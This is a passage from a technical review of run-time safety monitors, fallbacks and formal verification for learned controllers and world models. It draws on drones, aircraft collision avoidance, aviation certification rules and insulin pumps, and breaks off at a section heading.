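Many machines cannot stop safely at any moment. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and an aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 incident in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This manoeuvre was the fallback, so the recoverable set could include only states with enough height to complete it.

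Even a safe stop may be only temporary. A drone can brake and hover only while its battery lasts, so every state in its recoverable set must also leave enough charge to reach a landing place and land. Factory standards define approved stop states for machines, but a drone over a crowd may have no equivalent.

Handing control to a person takes time as well, so a drone that can hover safely should brake first and then call the pilot.

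The harm caused by stopping also affects where to set the alarm threshold. Stopping is better than continuing when pH > S, where p is the probability that an alarm is correct, H is the harm that stopping would prevent if the alarm is correct, and S is the harm that stopping would cause. If H is 50 times S, the machine should stop whenever p is above 2 per cent. If stopping is itself risky, as it is for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, H may be only four times S, and p must exceed 25 per cent. Alarms that are correct 17 per cent of the time would justify stopping in the first case but not in the second, where slowing down or changing lanes might be better.

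The machine also has to resume work after an intervention, often from a position that did not appear in its main controller's training data. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording runs in which the fallback takes over, then using some to train the controller and others to calibrate the filter, so that the calibration covers recovery actions.

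## Verifying the monitor itself

A monitor can itself fail. Suppose it is meant to close a tank's inlet valve before the tank overflows. A programming error may make it compute the wrong limit, or the program may be correct but the limit too high to prevent an overflow. The alarm may come too late for the valve to close. Or the level sensor may stick, giving both the controller and the monitor the same wrong reading. Engineers therefore need evidence that the monitor implements its rule, that obeying the rule keeps the machine safe, that the alarm comes in time, and that the monitor still works when the world model fails.

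### Deriving the check from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a mathematical model of a machine and its controller, prove that the model is safe, and derive the run-time check from the same model. Their example is a tank that holds at most m litres. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a net inflow f, in litres per second, and the amount of water x then changes at that rate. The model allows any flow that satisfies

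−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

If a tank has 0.2 litres of room left and its controller makes a decision every half second, the inflow can be at most 0.4 litres per second. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, can prove that a tank following this rule never overflows.

The real tank may behave differently from the model. Checking x ≤ m directly would not help, because that check fails only once the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether each real step is one that the model allows. If x₀ and x₁ are the amounts of water before and after a step of t seconds, the conditions are

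−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, x₁ = x₀ + f·t, x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The safety proof covers every step that the model allows, so it also covers any real step that passes the monitor. KeYmaera X derives the monitor's conditions automatically, which avoids mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, the model resets its clock to zero before each step. An engineer might copy this into the monitor as the condition t = 0, which every real step would violate.

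ModelPlex produces three monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a command proven safe. A model monitor compares successive measurements with the model, so it detects a leak or a stuck valve only after it has occurred. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would stay safe until the next decision even if the tank departed from the model by a stated amount. For example, if an unmetered pipe could add 0.1 litres per second, the limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible without some bound on how far the system may depart from its model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors do not reveal the whole state.

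The model in these proofs is a few lines of equations, not a learned world model. As in other run-time assurance designs, the planner can still use a world model of any size. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications that KeYmaera X has helped verify. The method is much harder to apply where engineers have no usable equations, as with the spilling sweets in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment.

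### From formula to working code

A formula that has been proven correct can still fail in software, because computers round numbers and programmers make mistakes. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof down to machine code. In the paper's example, a robot in a corridor may drive at up to V metres per second if the nearest obstacle is at least εV metres away, and must otherwise stop. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If it is unknown, the robot stops. A separate verified program rechecked the safety proof for this example in 6.5 seconds. Bohrer and colleagues also ran the resulting controllers on ordinary robot hardware.

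The proof assumes that the sensors are exact and that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. If the distance sensor reports 2 m when a wall is 20 cm away, the verified program will work correctly and still allow the robot to drive. The program also checks that no more than ε seconds have passed since the last decision, which detects delays but cannot prevent them. When a measurement violates the physical assumptions, the program leaves its control loop and switches to recovery code that has no guarantee.

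Large existing programs are harder to handle this way. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proved properties of a simplified vehicle model and then checked whether Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, stayed within that model in simulation. The simulated vehicles came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of their target points and 0.8 m/s of their target speeds. Earlier ModelPlex studies of vehicles used only simple simulators, so this is a step towards practical software. But the task was a simple drive on one map, and the monitor analysed recordings afterwards, so it could not have stopped the car.

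### Proving properties of a neural network

Many monitors contain a neural network, such as the value function in a latent safety filter. Engineers can use neural network verification to try to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region, including untested ones. For instance, they might try to prove that a failure score exceeds the alarm threshold whenever a drone is within half a metre of a wall.

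The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but the method records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers until the range is too wide to prove that the network is safe, even if it is.

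Exact methods avoid the problem but require a lot of computation. The common ReLU neuron returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an exact method may have to consider both cases for every neuron whose input can change sign within the region. With 50 such neurons, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) show what is feasible with a camera. One task is to balance a pole on a cart using camera images. No equation gives the image for each position of the cart and pole, so they trained a small decoder to generate it at 96 by 96 pixels. They call the decoder a deterministic world model, although ordinary equations of motion predict the next state. They then computed bounds on everything the decoder, controller and cart could do over 20 steps (0.4 seconds).

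The controller's largest layer has only about 37,000 weights, but after 800 seconds of computing, the method still could not prove whether the pole would tip beyond 12 degrees for 8.18 per cent of the set of starting conditions. A simpler way of dividing up the starting conditions left 21.88 per cent undecided. Tighter bounds also took longer to compute. Passing simple ranges through the network took 0.07 seconds per region but gave bounds 53 times as wide as those from a method that took 0.8 seconds. The slowest method took about 15 minutes and narrowed the bounds by only another quarter.

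These proofs apply to the drawn images, not to the real camera. When Geng and colleagues compared the two in simulation, the resulting paths differed by an average, over 20 starting states, of 0.8 per cent of the state range for the pole and 4.45 per cent for a braking car. An engineer cannot use these averages as a worst-case margin.

Verification tools are improving, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that compares their speed and scalability on standard hardware. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that very large models remain a severe problem because of their size and because it is hard to state what they should do. It recommends using proofs for smaller components and the interfaces between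 them.

Verification is also easier when it covers fewer states at a time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies this idea to learned functions that imply safety if they satisfy certain conditions in every state. Its monitor checks those conditions during operation, only for states the machine could soon reach. The case study is a satellite rendezvous.

A more basic problem with proofs about latent states is that they may not hold for the real system. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes conditions under which a guarantee learned in latent space also holds for the real system. These conditions require the latent dynamics to approximately match the true dynamics, and a hallucinating world model's dynamics do not.

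### How much testing can show

Testing does not require a model of the machine. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.05. Under this "rule of three", ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate takes about 300 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A trial can test a monitor's miss rate only if it contains a hazard, so 300 uneventful flights provide no evidence about misses.

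If a system runs for T hours without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T failures per hour. Aviation often uses a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, which would require 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 drones flying day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and a significant software change would restart the count. Industrial standards express their targets as safety integrity levels.

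Testing the model and the monitor separately takes far less time than testing them together. If the world model runs for 3,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is probably below 10⁻³ per hour. If the monitor catches 300 hazards out of 300, its miss rate is probably below 1 per cent. Multiplying these bounds gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, which would take 300,000 hours to demonstrate directly. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 per cent. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the model's real errors as reliably as it caught the test hazards.

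### When the model and monitor fail together

Engineers call an event that disables several protections at once a common-cause failure. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error 10⁻³ times per hour, and a tenth of those errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of that tenth and 1 per cent of the rest, so the accident rate is

10⁻³ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

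This is 11 times the rate calculated for independent failures. Cutting the monitor's 1 per cent miss rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the accident rate only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. To reach 2 × 10⁻⁵, engineers would have to reduce the share of errors that blind the monitor from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives an example in which a pallet blocks the camera that a robot's action model and safety layer share. The safety layer may then approve a movement because it relies on the same wrong information about the scene. The analysis suggests additional sensors, cautious behaviour when the view is blocked, or physical restrictions on the workspace. A second camera beside the first would probably not help, because the pallet would block both, but a laser scanner on the other side of the robot's path might.

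Common causes of failure also include shared power supplies, clocks and training data. If a monitor reads the world model's latent state, an error in that state can make both fail, as with the missing block in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

Engineers can measure the overlap by replaying recorded model errors and counting how many the monitor misses, but serious errors are rare. Even if the monitor catches all of 20 recorded errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 14 per cent. Catching all 20 would therefore not rule out an overlap as large as the one in the example above, where the monitor misses about 11 per cent of the model's errors.

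### Fault injection and simulation

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately. They might freeze a sensor, delay the camera images, add an undeclared payload or shut down the monitor's own process. They record whether an alarm follows and how long the machine takes to reach a safe state. These tests measure timing directly and can expose shared weaknesses quickly. In the Stanford example, covering the camera would reveal the problem in one trial.

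The detection rate measured by fault injection depends on the mix of faults injected. If a monitor catches all 90 frozen sensors in a test but none of 10 blocked views, its detection rate is 90 per cent. If blocked views cause half of the hazards in service and frozen sensors cause the other half, the rate in service will be 50 per cent. Fault injection also misses any kind of fault that nobody thought to include.

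Simulation can cover more combinations. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn a range for the probability of each change in a system's state. Their monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. For example, if a vehicle has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of entering a runway, a monitor for an approaching aircraft uses 30 per cent. The team repeatedly tests the monitor and collects more data where its risk estimates are too uncertain.

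Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. If real drivers enter the runway 50 per cent of the time, which is outside the learned range, the monitor may understate the risk. The ideal monitor can also be wrong in a particular case because it has only the sensor readings.

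### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A safety proof can become outdated after deployment, so engineers may want to keep testing its assumptions. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because their false alarms accumulate over repeated checks, as they do in the innovation test.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for one kind of safety argument. A barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B, so a starting value of 0.05 limits the chance to 5 per cent. When a network learns B from data, the condition on its expected value may be false,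 or may become false when the machine changes.

The monitor tests that condition by betting against it. It starts with M₀ = 1 and updates

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)).

The stake λₜ depends only on past data and is at most 1/Bₜ. The cap keeps M from going negative. If λ is 5, M grows by 10 per cent when B rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and shrinks by 10 per cent when B falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The monitor raises the stake when B has been rising and sets it to zero when B has been falling.

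If the certificate is valid, these bets cannot make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and the rate holds for the whole run however often the monitor checks. Unlike conformal prediction, this method needs no calibration runs. However, the guarantee applies to each run separately, so 1,000 runs could produce up to 50 false alarms on average.

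On two simulated systems with valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent, below the 5 per cent limit. Cao and colleagues then injected six faults into a simulated robot arm, such as rotating its commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. They tested each fault on three tasks from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 faulty runs. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of them (46.11 per cent). When the robot stopped at the alarm, this fell to 19 (10.56 per cent). The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

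For the robot, the monitor used a lower threshold early in each run, which gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. With these settings, the limit on false alarms is about 27 per cent per run. With the standard threshold, which limits false alarms to 10 per cent, the arm still left the workspace in 22.22 per cent of faulty runs. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

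The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. It also concerns the certificate, which can be wrong even when the machine is safe. In another simulated system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, although none became unsafe. Engineers could treat such an alarm as a reason to stop relying on the certificate, but they need a faster check for sudden dangers.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

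A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It connects the results of proofs, tests and monitoring, and should state what each result assumes. For the warehouse robot in Or's review, which drives at 1.2 m/s, part of the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping rule prevents collisions | Proof from the equations of motion | The brakes achieve 1.6 m/s² on this floor |
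| The software implements the rule | Verified compilation | The distance readings are accurate |
| The robot reacts in time | Fault injection with measured delays | The tests included the slowest case |
| The monitor works when the planner fails | A separate laser scanner and replayed planner errors | The recorded errors resemble those in service |

Setting out the argument this way helps engineers notice contradictions. Suppose the proof assumes a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, but the fault-injection tests measure 0.40. The robot travels another 0.18 m in the extra 0.15 seconds, which uses up almost all of its 0.2 m safety margin. The proof and the test may both be correct, but together they do not support the claim that the robot is safe.

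Zou (2026) warns in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such mismatches are a general problem, because perception models, simulators, monitors and safety cases may rest on different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. Zheng and colleagues propose shared written contracts that state what each component needs and what it should deliver. Tests can then look for violations of the same assumptions that the proofs use, and monitors can check those assumptions in service. Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem.

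### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model, which here need not be a neural network, describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The ModelPlex tank is a small example, with the flow equation as the world model, "never overflow" as the specification and KeYmaera X as the verifier.

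The main argument for this approach is that a proof can cover rare combinations of events that no feasible amount of testing would reach. People also don't need to trust whatever produced the proof, even if it was another AI system, because a much simpler program can check it.

Critics doubt that the world model and the specification can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbolic descriptions, not to the world, and that sufficiently detailed models and measurements are unattainable for many important threats. Engineers can bound the flow into a tank, but writing equations for how a crowd will react to a falling drone, or defining every unacceptable outcome, is much harder. Better automated theorem proving strengthens the verifier but does not solve either problem.

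Guaranteed safe AI is still a research goal at the scale its proponents intend. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned world models that are open to formal analysis, and presents them as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites early results in learning models whose error can be measured and in improving a controller with a safety guarantee. Even if the approach succeeds, machines will need run-time monitors to detect departures from the world model.

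## Aircraft, drones and spacecraft

World models have steered small drones in real flight. The learned systems tested on fighter aircraft and satellites are controllers, which choose actions directly. No published flight appears to have used a latent world model to steer a crewed aircraft or a spacecraft.

### What has flown

In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained a racing controller inside a DreamerV3 world model and flew it on a real four-rotor drone at up to 9 m/s. The controller received computer-rendered images, so the flights tested it with real motion but not a real camera. Rao and colleagues flew a drone outdoors that needed no camera, and its planner used a learned dynamics model directly during flight.

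In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) flew a drone with its sensor measurements periodically cut off. The drone carries a depth camera, and an onboard DreamerV3 model predicts both the depth images and the drone's motion. In one flight along a corridor with obstacles, the controller's input alternated between 2.5 seconds of real measurements and 5 seconds of predictions alone. The drone covered 24.7 m in 27.9 seconds without a collision, relying on predictions for 66 per cent of that time. The error in the predicted depth images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second of a prediction window to 0.048 beyond five seconds, then fell once the measurements resumed.

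The measurements returned on a fixed schedule. A monitor that controlled when they returned would have had to use an internal uncertainty signal.

Zanatta and colleagues also compared four models trained on different sets of obstacle layouts. In 200 simulated flights, the model trained on a single layout succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time on that layout and 54.5 per cent on an unfamiliar one with twice as many obstacles. The best of the four reached 72 per cent on the unfamiliar layout. In a real L-shaped corridor, the single-layout model failed all three attempts, while each of the others succeeded in all three. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. As in Hansen and Wang's tests, the model that started with the best images did not produce the most successful controller.

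The best-known tests on a full-size aircraft use the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that learned agents performed fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests in December 2022. According to Kohler, of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, an agent used live infrared data in April 2026 to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in one experiment that year. As a safeguard, test pilots on board can disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026).

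One set of X-62A flights included something like a model check. According to Defence Industry Europe, students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew more than 100 test points with a missile-evasion agent and gave feedback on algorithms that measured how closely real performance matched the simulator. A large mismatch would suggest that the simulator used to train the agent no longer represented the aircraft.

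*LeLaR* (2025) describes the first in-orbit demonstration of a learned attitude controller, which turns a small satellite called InnoCube to point in a chosen direction. The developers trained the controller entirely in simulation and compared it in orbit with the satellite's standard controller. A satellite that carries both could fall back on the standard one. The European space standards body, ECSS (2024), recommends a similar arrangement in its machine-learning handbook, with learned models placed inside a "safety cage".

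### Navigation integrity

Aviation already has a way to decide, without knowing the true error, whether a prediction is good enough to act on. This method, called integrity in satellite navigation, relies on three quantities.

- **The protection level** is a bound on the position error, which the receiver computes continuously. The true error should exceed it only with a very small probability.
- **The alert limit** is the largest error that the operation can tolerate.
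- **The time to alert** is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming unacceptable and the warning.

The aircraft may continue only while the protection level is below the alert limit. For a Category I approach, in which the pilot descends on instruments to about 60 m above the runway, international standards set a vertical alert limit of 35 m or less, a horizontal limit of 40 m and a time to alert of 6 seconds. The chance of an unacceptable error without a timely warning must be at most 2 in 10 million per approach.

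If the vertical error were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it would exceed 5.33σ about one time in 10 million, so the protection level would be 5.33σ. If σ is 5 m, the protection level is about 27 m and the approach can continue. If σ is 7 m, it is about 37 m and the receiver must warn the pilot, even if the actual error is only 2 m. Real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the ground networks that monitor the satellites inflate σ to cover them.

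A world model would first need an error bound in the same units as the alert limit. The image errors that Zanatta and colleagues report cannot be converted directly to metres. In another of their tests, the drone passed through a gap of 0.95 m, less than twice its own width. Even when centred, it had less than 24 cm of clearance on each side, so the alert limit would have to be smaller than that. The time to alert would also have to be much shorter. The drone flew at about 1 m/s during the sensor-free windows, so a six-second delay would last longer than the window and let the drone travel 6 m.

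The probability is harder to match, because conformal prediction would need about 5 million independent calibration cases to support an error rate of 2 in 10 million. Engineers could split the requirement, as navigation engineers do, into the rate of faults and the chance of missing one. If the model made a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, the monitor could miss at most one in 5,000 of those errors. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to catch every error in a representative sample of about 15,000.

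### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system intervenes as late as it safely can, whereas navigation integrity monitors warn early. It has been in service since 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Its designers ranked their requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted normal low flying.

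The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored terrain map and takes over when the path comes too close to the ground. Flight tests suggested that pilots seldom object to a recovery that begins within about 1.5 seconds of the last moment when it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

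The system's errors and delays must also fit within these 1.5 seconds. In the 2016 dive that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the F-16 lost over 900 feet per second, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. If a learned model could misjudge the height lost in the recovery by 500 feet, the terrain map could be wrong by 100 feet, and a 0.2-second delay added another 180 feet, the total of 780 feet would fit within that margin. If the model could be wrong by 1,500 feet, the designers would have to choose between interrupting pilots too early and sometimes starting the recovery too late.

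The design makes prediction easier because the model needs to be accurate only for the recovery manoeuvre, and only for a few seconds. Engineers can fly that manoeuvre repeatedly at different speeds, weights and angles and calibrate the model on the results, whereas a planner may choose any of hundreds of action sequences that nobody has flown.

### The rules in late 2026

Four documents matter most for a monitored learned component. ASTM F3269 is an industry practice for run-time assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper on machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a joint development standard that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out the US regulator's plans.

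| | Monitoring | Learning after approval | Models of dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | An onboard monitor and fallback bound the complex function | Not ruled out by the architecture | Possible, as one kind of complex function |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Onboard checks of operating domain, performance and unfamiliar inputs, plus data recording | No established route | Yes, in a section on surrogate models |
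| SAE International and EUROCAE draft | Mainly controls on development | Excluded | Possible if training is supervised |
| FAA roadmap | In-service monitoring, with run-time assurance as a research topic | A lower-priority research topic | Possible, as fast approximations of equations |

The 2021 edition of F3269 standardises the run-time assurance architecture, including a component that checks the complex function's inputs. The complex function can be a world model, but the designer still has to show that the monitor detects the right hazards and that the recovery works.

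Under EASA's guidance, an applicant must write requirements for checking the operational design domain and the model's performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), Torens and Gupta of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) interpret the guidance as making supervision of operating conditions mandatory. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance gives little detail on how to turn assumptions about a whole system into a domain for one neural network.

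EASA's section on surrogate models comes closest to covering a world model. A surrogate imitates a slower, more detailed simulation, and EASA lists flight dynamics as one use. The applicant must meet all the general objectives, establish how accurate the detailed simulation is, and deal with the uncertainty the surrogate adds, since it is "another step away from reality". A world model trained on flight recordings has no detailed simulation to be compared with, so the applicant would need another reference, such as measured flights held back from training.

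EASA's concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and Aviación al Día (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, both of which matter for controllers trained inside world models. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

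The SAE and EUROCAE standard is narrower. Aviation grades development rigour from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. The August 2025 draft covers only models trained offline with supervised learning, and only up to level C. A dynamics model arguably qualifies, because each recorded next state supplies the correct answer for training, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning inside that model does not. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

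The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers may use flight data to retrain a learned system, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. Engineers have more freedom with experimental aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes engineers developing, testing and installing updates to the X-62A's agents within hours.

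The FAA planned research by the end of 2025 into whether a digital twin, a computer model that receives the real aircraft's measurements, could check an AI system during operation. The monitor would then contain a dynamics model, whose errors would need the same scrutiny as the AI system's. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, still describes doubt about how to certify such applications with confidence.

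### A worked verification: collision avoidance

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems shows how a proof can define a monitor. Its drone version, ACAS Xu, originally stored its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed these into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and heading, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

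In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verification program called Reluplex to test whether these networks obeyed rules for every input in a region. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, and the program handles a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. It proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close by on the left. For another, it found an input for which the network broke a rule about which advice may follow earlier advice to turn weakly left.

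Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an aircraft use the networks where a proof supports their advice and keep the original tables for regions where the proof fails. The run-time monitor then only has to look up which region the aircraft is in, and the system never acts on unproven advice from a network. If a tenth of a 2-gigabyte table had to stay, for example, the system would need about 200 megabytes of memory.

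Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, more than the 9,000 parameters in the latent dynamics model of Rao and colleagues. Size alone would not prevent a proof about one step of a small world model, but a proof about a whole rollout would be much harder. A world model trained on flight data also lacks the trusted tables that ACAS Xu had to compare its networks with and to fall back on.

### Does a good monitor justify a less trusted controller?

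F3269 assumes that a monitor and fallback can lower the assurance level a learned controller needs, which is the main attraction of run-time assurance. Few learned controllers could fly if they all had to meet level A, the strictest level. ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, already allows such a reduction when two independent functions must both fail to cause a catastrophe. Both can then be developed at level B, or one at level A and the other at level C. Level C is also the highest that the SAE and EUROCAE draft allows, so a level A monitor and fallback might bring a learned controller within the draft's scope even on a large aircraft. A small drone may not need this reduction, because the FAA suggests that level D can be appropriate there even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

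The FAA has not accepted the argument in general. In its roadmap, it asks whether the monitor's model is correct, how much confidence the fallback deserves, and why the fallback is not the primary system if it can guarantee safety. In many designs, the answer to the last question is that the fallback cannot complete the mission. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre, for example, is excellent at avoiding the ground, though it cannot take the aircraft to its destination. But if a fallback could complete the whole mission nearly as well as the learned controller, the case for flying the learned controller would be weak.

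How much confidence a run-time monitor and its fallback can provide depends partly on the controller. Suppose the monitor and fallback together fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. The accident rate is then 10⁻⁷ per hour if the learned controller needs them once every 1,000 hours, but 10⁻³ per hour if it needs them ten times an hour. A regulator must therefore see evidence of how often the controller will need the fallback, including in conditions where its world model is poor.

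EASA's guidance requires both assurance of the learning process and monitoring in operation, which is the stronger position for world models. A verified monitor can justify less rigorous assurance of the model for the hazards the monitor covers, provided that it is independent of the model and that tests have bounded how often it must act. A latent safety filter meets neither condition by default, since it shares the planner's world model and may intervene often.

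## Medical devices and surgical robots

Automated insulin delivery is the main medical case for monitoring a predictive model, because the device acts on its own forecasts day and night. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over time, and can also make the blood dangerously acidic. Too much insulin can lower glucose far enough to cause a coma or death.

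### The insulin loop

A wearable sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a model predicts future levels, and a controller sets the pump's dose. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump delivers a small continuous flow, called basal insulin, to balance the glucose the liver releases, and larger doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. Insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can remain active for seven hours or more, so a controller that reacted only to the latest reading would always respond too late.

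*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) lists four commercial systems: Medtronic's MiniMed series, Tandem's Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX. It describes a predictor only for Control-IQ, which uses a simple linear regression to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. It names no commercial system that runs a neural-network world model. Manufacturers may have changed their algorithms since then, but the neural glucose models described below are all for research.

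Simple rules limit the effect of a bad forecast. One caps the insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. If active insulin decays with a time constant of 240 minutes, a 4-unit bolus leaves 4 × e^(−120/240) ≈ 2.4 units after two hours. With a cap of 5 units, the pump could then add at most 2.6. A second rule suspends delivery when measured or predicted glucose falls below a threshold. When the controller can no longer be trusted, for example because the sensor signal has dropped out, a third rule typically returns the pump to a basal rate that the user and clinician set in advance.

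The cap and the preset rate still work when the model is wrong because they do not depend on the forecast. Suspension on predicted glucose does, so if the model wrongly predicts a rise, the pump suspends only when the measured glucose is already low.

### Why suspending insulin may be too late

An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, call this one-sided control. When they wrote, pumps could deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, only in research, so the person had to correct an overdose with juice or another fast sugar.

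Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and 1.5 units are still active when the pump suspends delivery at 100 mg/dL. Glucose could fall by another 60 mg/dL, to a dangerous 40, although glucose released by the liver would reduce the drop. Whether the person is in a recoverable state therefore depends on the glucose reading, the active insulin, and whether someone is awake to respond to the alarm, because eating is part of the fallback.

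Keeping insulin delivery suspended is also unsafe, since the liver keeps releasing glucose and the person needs basal insulin to balance it. Other devices are even less able to stop safely. A ventilator has to keep the patient breathing, so its fallback must be a fixed setting or a person with a hand pump, and a surgical robot that freezes may still be pulling on tissue.

### How a network can learn that insulin raises glucose

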